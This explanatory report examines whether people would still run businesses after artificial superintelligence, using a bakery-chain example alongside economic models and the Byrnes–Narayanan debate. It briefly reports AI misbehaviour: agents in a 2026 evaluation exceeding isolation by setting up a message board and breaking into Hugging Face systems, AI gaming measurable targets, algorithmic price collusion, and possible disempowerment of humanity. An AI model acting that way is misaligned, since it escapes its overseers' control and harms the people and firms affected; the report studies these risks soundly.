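# Would people still run businesses after artificial superintelligence?

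## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, including managing and inventing. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what business would look like if it existed. In much of their writing, they assume that people would still found and run companies, with far better tools. Critics reply that a superintelligence would found and run the companies too.

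This disagreement is partly factual and partly about what the terms mean. "Running a business" can mean managing it, owning it or signing its papers, and writers on advanced AI often have quite different systems in mind.

### How capable the AI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do roughly all the thinking work people do, at about human level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard that no single person meets. *Taking AGI Literally*, by the economist Cunningham, also includes every physical task, which the AI would do through a robot. These definitions differ greatly in practice.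 An AI with median human ability at desk work could keep a bakery's accounts about as well as an ordinary bookkeeper, while Cunningham's AGI could also shape the loaves and drive the van.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines superintelligence as a system that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The report compares the size of such a group to that of a large corporation, so a superintelligence would outperform the whole company, not just its chief executive. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a formal definition, which depends on both how skilled each AI agent is and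 how well the agents work together. A superintelligence would still face physical limits, such as the time dough takes to rise.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, on which a superintelligence working alone does as well as the same system with a large group of people helping it. They set it aside, partly because readers may be tempted to conclude from it that people would be obsolete. They argue that even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards things that people find worthwhile. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people would still run businesses, since a customer can want rye bread without running the bakery.

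### What a firm is

In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled wondering as a student why anyone needs managers if prices co-ordinate production as well as economists believed. His answer was that using a market has costs, because buyers and sellers have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they get and settle disputes. A firm survives where directing the work from inside costs less than buying it piece by piece, and less than another firm would spend on the same job. Coase had written decades earlier, in *The Nature of the Firm*, that price movements direct production outside the firm and an "entrepreneur-co-ordinator" directs it inside. A bakery, for example, buys its flour at a market price, but its manager tells an employee to make the rye loaves.

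A firm is also a legal entity. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe firms as fictional entities that corporate law creates. The legal firm and the economic one usually coincide, but AI systems could direct a great deal of production without registering a company. There could also be registered companies in which nobody directs anything.

By Coase's reasoning, AI could either shrink firms or enlarge them. More work could move from firms to markets if AI makes bargaining and contracting very cheap, but firms could grow enormous if it makes internal co-ordination very cheap. Hadfield and Koh point out that several things that limit the size of firms today, such as slow communication and workers' dislike of work, seem to be human traits that AI agents might not share.

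In this report, a business is human-run if people make the decisions that matter, whatever tools they use, and AI-run if AI systems make those decisions, even if people own it or sign its papers. The distinction is not always clear. An owner who reads every proposal from an AI and sometimes refuses one is still running the business. If she has approved every proposal for five years because her earlier refusals always lost money, it is hard to say what she contributes beyond a signature.

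### Six roles in one bakery chain

People in and around a chain of eight bakeries, for example, hold at least six different roles, and AI could take over each in a different way.

| Role | What the person does | What it would mean for AI to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Bakes, serves, drives, keeps the books | Robots and software work the shifts |
| Manager | Sets prices and rotas, hires, dismisses, picks suppliers | An AI decides and the staff follow its instructions |
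| Founder | Saw that a town lacked a good bakery and raised the money to open one | An AI finds the openings and starts the new ventures |
| Legal director | Holds a post that the law requires and answers for the company | The law lets an AI hold the post, or drops the requirement |
| Owner | Holds the shares, takes the profit, can sell or close the chain | An AI holds property in its own name, or the owner's instructions stop having any effect |
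| Customer | Chooses, pays for and eats the bread | An AI does the choosing, or production no longer serves people at all |

Suppose the founder, who still owns the chain, gives an AI control of prices, rotas and orders. The shop managers lose their jobs, while the bakers keep theirs and take instructions from the AI. The founder still signs the annual filings, which makes her a nominal director, meaning a person who holds a legally required post while an AI makes the decisions. The chain is now an AI-run company with human staff, a human director and a human owner. If she later sells her shares to a pension fund, people still own the business through the fund, though hardly any of them know where it trades.

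Robots could instead take over all the cooking and serving while the founder still decides where to open and what to sell. The business would have no employees, but a human would still run it. Mass unemployment and the end of human management are separate predictions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The law bears most directly on the director's role. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that allowing entities to exist without human managers tests the limits of existing law. Hadfield and Koh consider going further and giving AI agents legal personhood, so that an agent would have assets a court could seize to pay damages. An agent that can hold assets can in principle own a business, such as a bakery.

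AI might take over some of the customer's role, even though it looks like the safest of the six because people consume the goods. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to act as proxy consumers that recommend or buy things for people, and these agents might represent their users' tastes badly. They also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If nobody can perfectly identify the machines that copy themselves too readily, those machines spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on a special assumption, but it shows that one can coherently imagine an economy in which even the customer's role disappears.

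Customers' tastes could also protect other roles. Relational goods are goods and services that buyers value partly because a person helped make or provide them. If people will pay extra for bread from a human baker, bakers keep some work, but those buyers may or may not care who sets the baker's rota.

### Labour, capital and compute

Economists divide the sources of production into labour and capital. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes labour as human mental and physical effort, and notes that capital includes factories and data centres, not just money. In the bakery chain, a baker's shift and a manager's planning are labour, while the ovens, vans and shops are capital.

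The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. Suppose the chain has 900,000 pounds left in a year after paying for flour, electricity and other supplies, and 600,000 of that goes to wages. Its labour share is two thirds, which is also the figure Cunningham uses in a standard model of the whole economy.

AI is hard to place in this division between labour and capital. An AI manager does what a person used to do, so Cunningham counts AGI as extra labour. But the money that once paid the manager's salary now goes to whoever owns the chips the AI runs on, as capital income. Here, only payments to people count towards the labour share. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) concludes that with AGI and ever more computing capacity this share converges to zero. The share can shrink without pay falling. If total income grew a hundredfold while the wage bill stayed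 the same, the share would drop from two thirds to under one per cent.

The labour share also doesn't measure who is in charge. It would be high if an AI managed well-paid human bakers, while a woman who ran a fully automated bakery chain and lived on its profits would add almost nothing to it.

Compute, the computing capacity on which AI runs, is the scarce input in several economic models. It matters for management because, as Imas and colleagues stress, human expertise is in fixed supply, whereas firms can copy an AI's abilities for the cost of the compute. A talented bakery manager can run one chain, but with good software, every bakery in the country could have the same excellent manager.

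Scarce compute is also the main reason to think people might keep some work even if AI does everything better. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. If an hour of compute is worth more in drug research than in planning rotas, it may be more profitable to leave the rotas to a person, provided she will accept a wage no higher than the work is then worth.

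### Obedience and number

Every later claim depends on whether AI systems still do what their owners want. Owning a bakery means being able to decide how it is run. If a superintelligent manager quietly pursues goals other than the owner's, the owner still has legal title but no longer controls the business.

Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to writing a contract, because a designer can't specify in advance everything an AI should aim at, just as a contract can't cover every case. Developers build agents to optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Researchers call this the alignment problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a version of it that can occur without AI turning against people. Autonomous systems hit the targets that people can measure, while the gap between those targets and what people intend keeps widening. An AI told to raise the chain's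 customer ratings might do so without improving the bread.

Less capable AI systems have already disobeyed instructions. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode is good evidence that developers can't take obedience for granted. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be harder to control or might arrive together with better methods of control.

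The other condition is whether there are many competing systems or one dominant one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI societies could consist of one or a few vast collectives of similar agents that share everything they learn, or of very diverse systems that organise themselves through something like a market. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes the first arrangement within a single company, which appears from outside as one unified intelligence. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports the opposite view, called "Patchwork AGI", of a decentralised economy of many limited agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify.

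Which of these has come about depends on how many separate owners or goals the AI systems have, not on how many copies are running. A thousand bakeries with a thousand AI managers look like competitors, but if every manager is a copy of the same model, they may act alike without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

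The effect of each condition depends on the other. With many obedient systems, owners keep formal control of their businesses, but competition pushes them to use it less, because a rival who lets the AI decide will do better. With one obedient system, whoever controls it can let other people run businesses and can later withdraw that permission. If the systems do not obey, their number affects how they deal with one another, and people hold whatever roles are useful to the systems or that the systems leave to them.

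### The two positions and the available evidence

On one view, people would still run businesses after artificial superintelligence. AI would let founders do more, but people would still set the goals, check the results and bear legal responsibility. Those who hold this view expect the size and staffing of firms to change a great deal.

The opposing view is that people would make worse decisions than AI, and make them more slowly, so having them run a business would hurt it. On this view, an owner who can start thousands of ventures at once by leaving them to AI also has little reason to run one personally. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* accuses economists of assuming that "structurally, not much happens" after AGI. Some people who hold this view doubt that companies would exist at all.

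Nobody has observed an economy with superintelligence. Rock and Talamàs, who write about firms under transformative AI, set out research questions and measurement problems, which fairly reflects the state of knowledge. A useful answer has to specify which role it is about, how capable the AI is, and whether the systems obey and compete. Six kinds of evidence bear on the question.

- Informal argument can expose a forecast that contradicts itself, for instance one that grants superintelligence and then treats it as a clever assistant.
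- Economic models work out what follows for pay, employment and the size of firms from stated assumptions, and Imas and colleagues are explicit that their own scenarios are not forecasts.
- Trials of AI-run businesses show how present systems cope with real money, stock and customers, and where they still need rescuing.
- Company law determines which posts a person must fill today, and so how much human involvement an AI-run company needs on paper.
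- History offers cases in which owners handed control to hired managers or machines displaced a trade, though never one in which the replacement was better at everything.
- Surveys record what experts expect and what buyers say they would pay a person to do, and both groups are answering about a world they have not seen.

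## Arguments over whether people would still found and run companies

Most of the writing on this question is informal. People reason in essays, talks and comment threads about what a superintelligence could do and how business owners would respond. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks the question most directly in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (2026), a post he adapted from a longer piece he wrote two years earlier.

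Byrnes offers the question of who will run the companies as a way to start a conversation. He believes that keeping AI under human control would be an unprecedented challenge, if it is possible at all. Many other people expect AI to remain a tool, either because they can't picture anything else or because they think ordinary regulation and civil society will be enough. The two groups tend to talk past each other, and asking the question brings out how capable each group thinks the AI will be.

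### Seven reasons for answering no

Some people answer that the best humans will always be better at founding and running companies than large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Byrnes agrees, but he asked about AI of any kind, so his argument doesn't depend on how good current models are. He thinks much more powerful designs are possible, since human brains can already found and run companies.

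Others say that the best humans will always beat any AI. Byrnes disputes this by going through the advantages people seem to have. A founder has years of experience, but thousands of copies of an AI could each try to run a company and pool what they learn. He concedes that this would be less efficient than it sounds, because some lessons build on earlier ones. People form relationships, but users also grew attached to the chatbot model GPT-4o, and many were angry when OpenAI withdrew it. People can also walk into a factory, but Byrnes thinks that robots lack good software much more than good hardware. He cites a household robot that students built with about 30,000 dollars of parts, which can make coffee, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry while a person operates it remotely. Even without robots, an AI could pay someone a low wage to carry a camera and microphone around and repeat what it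 whispered in their ear.

Others argue that people and AI will always be equally good at business. Byrnes suspects they don't really believe business takes skill. Jeff Bezos built Amazon by deciding whom to hire and fire, what to delegate, what to approve and what to tell investors, and Byrnes thinks he himself would have done all this far worse. Byrnes would do it better than a current LLM, which would do it better than a monkey at a typewriter. He sees no reason why skill should stop at Bezos's level, since Bezos would have been a better chief executive with 240 hours a day to study his customers and markets. Even if AI only ever matched the best founders, Byrnes thinks it would outcompete them, because founders like Bezos are rare and a company could run the software on every chip it could buy.

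Byrnes spends little time on legal bans, because he expects companies to get around them by appointing nominal directors. He has more sympathy for the idea that entrepreneurs would rather stay in charge and ask an AI for advice. He calls it "a really nice vision" and thinks many great businesses might start that way. But he adds that it takes only one person to ask why they should create one great business when they could create 100,000 at once.

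He imagines this person starting a conglomerate called "Everything, Inc.", whose millions of AIs look for business opportunities and found, run and staff tens of thousands of ventures. One AI has robots building solar cells in the desert, another runs biology experiments and patents the results, and another buys land for a gas station in Hoboken. The company spends its profits on more chips, which run more AIs, which start more ventures, until the owner is a quadrillionaire. Byrnes admits that this is a caricature and that the real process could be more gradual and involve many owners, but he thinks the incentive to leave decisions to AI would be just as strong.

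Byrnes accepts two reasons why AIs might not end up running companies. The world might permanently ban AI research before it produces a competent chief executive, or AIs might exterminate or permanently disempower humanity and then have no use for companies as we know them. He expects one of these to happen and thinks the second is much more likely, though he doesn't defend that view in the post. He therefore doesn't expect an economy of AI-run companies. He is arguing against the picture, familiar from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, in which powerful AI exists and people somehow remain the protagonists.

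### The argument step by step

Byrnes doesn't number his premises, but his argument amounts to this:

1. Human brains are physical things, and some of them can found and run companies. A machine could therefore do it too, and could probably do it better, because nothing suggests that brains are the best possible design.
2. Founding and running a company takes skill, and more skilful decisions make more money.
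3. Anyone who has software with this skill can run as many copies as they have chips.
4. An owner who lets AIs make all the decisions will outgrow owners who make their own.
5. No law, shared preference or catastrophe stops owners from doing this.

If all five premises are true, AIs will found and run almost all companies. Byrnes rejects the last premise, and so the conclusion, because he expects a ban or a catastrophe. By his argument, people who expect superintelligence to arrive peacefully and still expect humans to run businesses have to say which premise is wrong.

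The argument also depends on AIs obeying their owners and handing over the profits. Byrnes doubts that people can keep such systems under control, so he presumably doubts this too. A machine could run a company, but that doesn't show whether or when anyone will build such a machine.

### How competition could remove human decision-makers

A great deal depends on how much faster a business grows when its owner delegates to AI. Suppose 1,000 bakery owners start with chains of the same size. 999 of them make their own decisions, and their chains grow by 5 per cent a year. The last owner leaves everything to AI, and her chain grows by 40 per cent a year. After about 24 years, it is as large as all the others combined. If it grows by 7 per cent a year instead, this takes about 366 years.

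Byrnes has reasonable grounds for expecting a large difference if superintelligence exists, because the AI would make better and faster decisions and manage thousands of ventures at once. But he doesn't estimate how large the difference would be, and some limits on growth apply to every owner. A new shop takes time to build, whoever orders it. The owner in the example would also run out of people who want bread long before her business was as large as 999 others, so she would have to move into other trades. That is presumably why Byrnes's conglomerate does a bit of everything.

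In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that an AI trying to start a business alone would have to compete with people who use AI, not with unaided people. This raises the standard for both AI and humans. She suggested that people might eventually have to leave even high-level strategy to AI because every other company was doing so, and would then be chief executives "on paper".

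In *The capitalist agent*, a forum essay, the shift to AI-run companies is sudden. Someone leaks a full set of AI agents that can write a company's emails, take its phone calls and draft its contracts, and everyone tries to start an AI-run business. Companies that keep human managers are then at a "fundamental structural disadvantage". The shift is more gradual in *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective. People in positions that the law reserves for humans leave more and more of their work to AI, until AI essentially runs a clear majority of new companies.

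"Everything, Inc." depends on one very ambitious owner and a large lead. Cotra's version requires only that each owner fear a competitor will get better advice and follow it more quickly, even if no owner is ambitious or likes the result. This seems to be the stronger argument, because an owner who prefers to stay in charge can still go bankrupt by acting on that preference.

Competition removes human managers only where it threatens the business. A baker who owns her shop, covers her costs and doesn't want to expand can carry on beside a much larger rival. Her business is at risk only if the rival takes her customers or bids up rent and the price of flour. Some human-run businesses could survive this way even if AI-run companies produced nearly everything.

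AIs could run "almost all" companies, the share Byrnes asks about, without any human-run business closing. If people run a million firms and AIs found another 99 million, people run one per cent of the total. Whether they minded would depend on how much of the land, money and customers their firms still had.

### The case for slow change and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case for expecting slower change, with people in control throughout. Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist whose team evaluates AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. By "normal", he and Sayash Kapoor mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions take it up. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They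 present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan (2026) described four stages: researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users find out what works, and whole organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even among software engineers, who took up AI early.

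His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts, and owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which did not work. Owners took 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power wherever it was useful, to arrange factories around the assembly line, and to change how they trained and hired people. By the same reasoning, an AI that could run a bakery chain tomorrow would still have to deal with suppliers, insurers and food inspectors whose rules and habits assume a human manager.

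Narayanan also explained in the keynote why owners shouldn't hand over important decisions yet. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, in which case an owner could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Benchmarks usually give the same score in both cases. His team measured consistency separately, along with how agents cope with small changes, whether they can tell when they have failed and whether people can undo the damage. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

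He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties that running a company requires: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision.

Much of Narayanan's case rests on what people's jobs consist of. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver a product they understand well enough to answer for. Coding agents speed up the writing, but that was perhaps a third of the work, so even if it took no time, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. Narayanan compares the engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He expects the same in many professions, with people's main work becoming understanding AI systems, judging their results and deciding what they should do.

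He thinks a superintelligence wouldn't change this, because learning and tools limit human performance more than biology does. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. He sees AI as one more tool, so people get more capable as it improves. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and thinks we can ensure that the people win.

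He also doesn't believe that any laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work. A system might produce brilliant ideas for medicines, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Other obstacles include regulation, the unwritten knowledge of professionals and the effort of connecting AI to existing systems. He says people will gradually remove these obstacles even if the models never improve again.

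The economic figures so far fit this account and Byrnes's equally well. Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 per cent. These figures are consistent with Byrnes's account because he never expected LLMs to run companies better than people do.

The case for delay is strong, but it is less clear why people would keep control once the delay is over. Just as a new factory had no old layout to tear out, a company founded by an AI would have no old practices to replace, although it would still face the same inspectors and insurers. If human decisions are the slow part of the job, as Narayanan says, a competitor that automated them would gain far more than one that automated only the coding. Regulated professions may well be the last to change, but Cotra's worry was about where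 the first explosive effects would appear, which doesn't depend on the most cautious adopters. The blogger oliviahelens also argues, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

When Cotra asked Narayanan about a world in which human chief executives defer to AI because all their competitors do, he answered, "I think we're definitely headed for that world." He expected this to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to relying on the internet, which no company could compete without today.

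The comparison seems weak, because the internet only transmits a chief executive's decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that an AI to which Tim Cook could hand most decisions about Apple would be nothing like a normal technology, and might well be conscious. Someone replied that a chief executive could defer to many narrow systems, each good at one kind of decision and none close to human-level general intelligence. That is possible, though someone or something would still have to combine their advice into a strategy.

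By July 2026 Narayanan was putting more weight on what people should allow. He said a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, is "already dystopian" even if the AI is aligned, because of its consequences for human dignity and democratic government. He objected to treating that future as inevitable and relying on alignment to make it safe. This is consistent with his earlier answer if a chief executive who follows an AI's advice can still refuse it. If every refusal risks ruining the company, that arrangement begins to look much like AI running the company.

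### The exception for a discontinuity

Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that his framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

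They don't think self-improving AI would lead automatically to superintelligence. Narayanan says that people confuse four different goals: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company could claim to have self-improving AI after automating little more than trial and error with a model's settings, or after replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world who work on AI. He expects self-improvement in the near future to help mostly with things a computer can check, such as speed. Creativity is much harder, partly because nobody has a clear test for it.

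The exception matters a great deal here, since superintelligence might arrive through a sudden jump in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the period they describe. They write that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Narayanan told Cotra that a world of entirely AI-run companies is too far off to reason about usefully today. Their work therefore helps with the questions of how long people might stay in charge and what could help them do so, but not with who would run companies afterwards.

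### How well Byrnes's premises survive

It is hard to deny that a machine could in principle run a company. Narayanan's point about tools complicates the comparison with brains, because people who run companies rely on accountants, lawyers and knowledge written down by earlier generations. But an AI could learn from the same books and use the same tools, and Byrnes expects it to. Narayanan also has a more specific doubt about creativity. People improve their understanding of a problem as they work on it, sometimes overnight, and he says that current systems can't do this. He calls his explanation a hypothesis that needs testing. Even if it is right, it applies mainly to current designs, which Byrnes also expects to fall short.

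In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan questioned whether running a company successfully is an ability that an AI could have. Success means having an edge over rivals, and no copy of an AI has an edge if everybody can run the same one. This is a good objection to the idea that "Everything, Inc." would make enormous profits, and Byrnes partly concedes it when he imagines billions of copies "viciously competing" in every niche. But it doesn't show that human managers could compete with AI. If all bakeries but one had the same excellent AI manager, none would earn unusual profits from it, and the bakery without it would lose money.

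A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that owners will automate a task only if AI does it for less than a person's wage. The commenter cited a study of computer vision in which much of the automation that was technically possible was not worth paying for, and therefore asked what a fully autonomous business would cost compared with a human-run one.

Byrnes replied with an earlier passage of his about an "AGI Jeff Bezos". He says such an AI would be so valuable precisely because nobody can list the tasks it would do. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented one. Byrnes argues that an AI that could do every task Bezos had ever done would still not have automated Bezos, because his value lay in working out how to do new things. He adds that AGIs of this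 kind would make so many decisions so quickly that people could not realistically keep track of whether the decisions were good.

This argument answers the idea that owners would automate a founder's job one familiar task at a time, but it doesn't address the price. Few bakeries would pay for an AGI that could run a company like Jeff Bezos if it needed a whole data centre to think for an hour. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less compute than today's LLMs, but that is a prediction about designs nobody has built.

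However, the higher cost of AI would probably protect managers' jobs less than other workers' jobs. Suppose the bakery chain, which has 900,000 pounds a year left after supplies, has a human manager who costs 60,000 pounds a year, and an AI manager would cost 120,000. If the AI's decisions raised the 900,000 by a tenth, the chain would gain 90,000 for an extra 60,000, so the AI would be worth the higher cost. A robot at the till that cost twice as much as a person would bring in little extra money, so the person would keep the job.

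Another reader thought that the best arrangement for a long time would be a human chief executive with AI managers. In human organisations, the reader argued, information passes through layers of managers who each have their own interests, so decisions get worse as a company grows. AI managers could avoid this even if none of them were as good as a talented person. The reader compared them to a computer opponent in a strategy game, which plans poorly overall but can control every unit on the map at once. The reader suggested that such a system might already be possible with today's LLMs, citing evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as people, but thought that a very good chief executive would improve it.

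If that is right, middle managers lose their jobs long before the founder does. This is a plausible picture of the years before superintelligence, and a company organised this way would still be human-run. The picture is much harder to defend after superintelligence. A chief executive who overrules an AI improves the result only if she is right more often than the AI when they disagree. She would presumably be right against a superintelligence only rarely, and she would have no reliable way to tell when, though she could still tell it what she wants from the business.

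The reader who proposed this also thinks that even an obedient AI would abandon companies in favour of one large system whose parts all share the same information. Whether that system ultimately defers to humans would be a separate matter. Byrnes, by contrast, connects the end of companies with AIs that have killed or disempowered people.

This objection seems right. The costs that Coase used to explain why firms exist could be very different for copies of one AI that share everything they know. "Everything, Inc." is already closer to a single system than to an economy of separate businesses, whatever its ventures are called. Scarce land and electricity would still have to be allocated, but a central system might do this without prices or companies. People might then have no businesses to run but still decide what the system produced, or they might have thousands of small businesses that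 the system let them keep because they enjoyed them.

### What the two sides disagree about

Many of these disputes are about whether superintelligence will arrive, and how suddenly. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, and that a very general AI will then reach the rest of the economy with little warning. Narayanan thinks that AI has to learn much of what it needs inside real organisations, which slows everything down. His view can be partly tested well before superintelligence exists. He told Cotra in 2025 that his views would change substantially if AI companies were rapidly giving their own systems the authority of team leaders and control over purchasing and large sums of money. A general-purpose personal assistant that worked well as soon as people installed it would also be "a big shift".

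A person can side with Narayanan on all of this and still agree with Byrnes about what would happen once superintelligence exists. That includes whether owners would leave decisions to a much better manager, whether the manager would obey, and whether it would use companies at all. On the first question, Byrnes, Cotra and Narayanan have surprisingly similar views, since all three expect competition to push people towards relying on AI.

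Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Byrnes about whether AI would obey people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. Byrnes thinks it may be impossible. But they may be discussing different kinds of AI, because in their guide Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if their worldview is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong as a whole than slightly wrong.

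Finally, they disagree about how much politics can do. Byrnes thinks that anything both technologically possible and extremely profitable will happen sooner or later unless some force prevents it. Narayanan is trying to organise such a force. He and Kapoor describe their position as a prescription as much as a prediction, so even if they are right that people can keep control of companies, people could still lose it because too few governments acted. A rule that kept people in charge of bakeries might make bread worse or more expensive, and it would be hard to maintain if AI-run bakeries across the border could sell to the same customers.

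## Economic models of wages when AI can do all work

An owner's choice between a person and an AI for a job depends partly on what each costs. Economists have studied this comparison mostly for employees. Comparative advantage is their best-known reason for expecting people to keep paid work even when an AI does everything better.

Noah Smith, who writes a popular economics blog, brought this argument to a wide audience in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every conceivable task better than people. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people would have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. In one of his examples, a venture capitalist called Marc types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would leave him less time for deals.

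The essay, which Smith reposted in 2026, applies the same reasoning to AI. In its example, the compute used for a one-hour doctor's appointment could produce $1,000 of value in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 in the same appointment. The AI is five times as productive as the human at medicine, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work, so the human sees the patient.

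Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses the example of radiologists. Algorithms already read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but AI is still bad at talking to patients and judging whether an abnormality needs treatment. A superintelligence would do all of this better than people, who would keep the work only if the AI had something more valuable to do.

### What an hour of human work is worth

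Suppose that in an hour, a copy of an AI can write 100 reports or do 10 audits, while a person can write one report or do half an audit. The AI is 100 times as productive at reports and 20 times at audits. But each audit the AI does takes time in which it could have written 10 reports, while the person could have written only 2 in the time she needs for an audit, so she has the comparative advantage in audits.

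In an hour she does half an audit, which would take the AI a twentieth of an hour. An employer who can rent the AI will therefore pay her at most 5 per cent of the price of an AI-hour for an hour's work. That is up to $50 if an AI-hour costs $1,000, and up to half a cent if it costs 10 cents. She might earn less if more people want to audit than clients need. Some of them will then have to write reports, which saves only a hundredth of an AI-hour per hour of work, and competition will pull everyone's pay towards 1 per cent of the price of an AI-hour.

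Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the general rule that employers use people for a task if the wage divided by a person's output is less than the price of compute divided by the AI's output. For audits, the wage divided by 0.5 has to be less than the price of an AI-hour divided by 10, so the wage must again be below 5 per cent of the price of an AI-hour.

An AI-hour can cost $1,000 only if all available chips are busy with work worth at least that much and nobody can quickly add more. If suppliers can run another copy for 10 cents an hour, including chips and electricity, competition will bring the price down to about 10 cents, however valuable the work is. Marc's secretary has a job because there is only one Marc, but critics such as Jan Kulveit object that anyone with enough chips can copy an AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith,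 argues more generally that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that no longer hold when AI is strong enough.

Hendrickson answers that new AI agents also need compute, so running more of them raises the price of compute. As AI improves, wages fall relative to that price until it makes sense to hire people for some work again. Smith argues that a richer society has more uses for AI, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising "without limit", however many chips there are.

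People would always have a comparative advantage in something, but in Hendrickson's account they stay employable because their relative pay falls. He concedes that comparative advantage would be "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if it left everyone at subsistence. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* similarly argues that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. Smith's answer also requires demand for compute to grow faster than supply, but very valuable AI would be a strong reason to build more chips.

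However, a wage of half a cent an hour may not be as bad as it sounds, because the prices of reports and audits fall along with the auditor's pay if AI does both kinds of work and compute is its only cost. The table also includes bread, which is assumed to still cost $5 a loaf because wheat needs land.

| | AI-hour costs $1,000 | AI-hour costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $10 | 0.1 cents |
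| Price of an audit | $100 | 1 cent |
| Most a person can earn in an hour | $50 | 0.5 cents |
| Audits that an hour's pay buys | Half | Half |
| Loaves that an hour's pay buys | 10 | One thousandth |

Cheap compute harms the auditor only because she also needs food and housing, which AI can't make from compute alone.

### Smith's later position

Smith has increasingly emphasized this problem. In 2026 he complained that readers thought he had promised good jobs however capable AI became. He had meant that such jobs were possible, and that a limit on the amount of AI could help preserve them if it didn't also apply to people. His two examples are scarce compute and restrictions on data centres' energy and land use.

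A limit on energy alone doesn't protect wages, because people need energy too. If companies can turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks this has happened on a smaller scale, for example when farms took most of the Colorado River's water and left some households short. He also compares people to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but lost their place in cities when motor vehicles made better use of urban land and human care.

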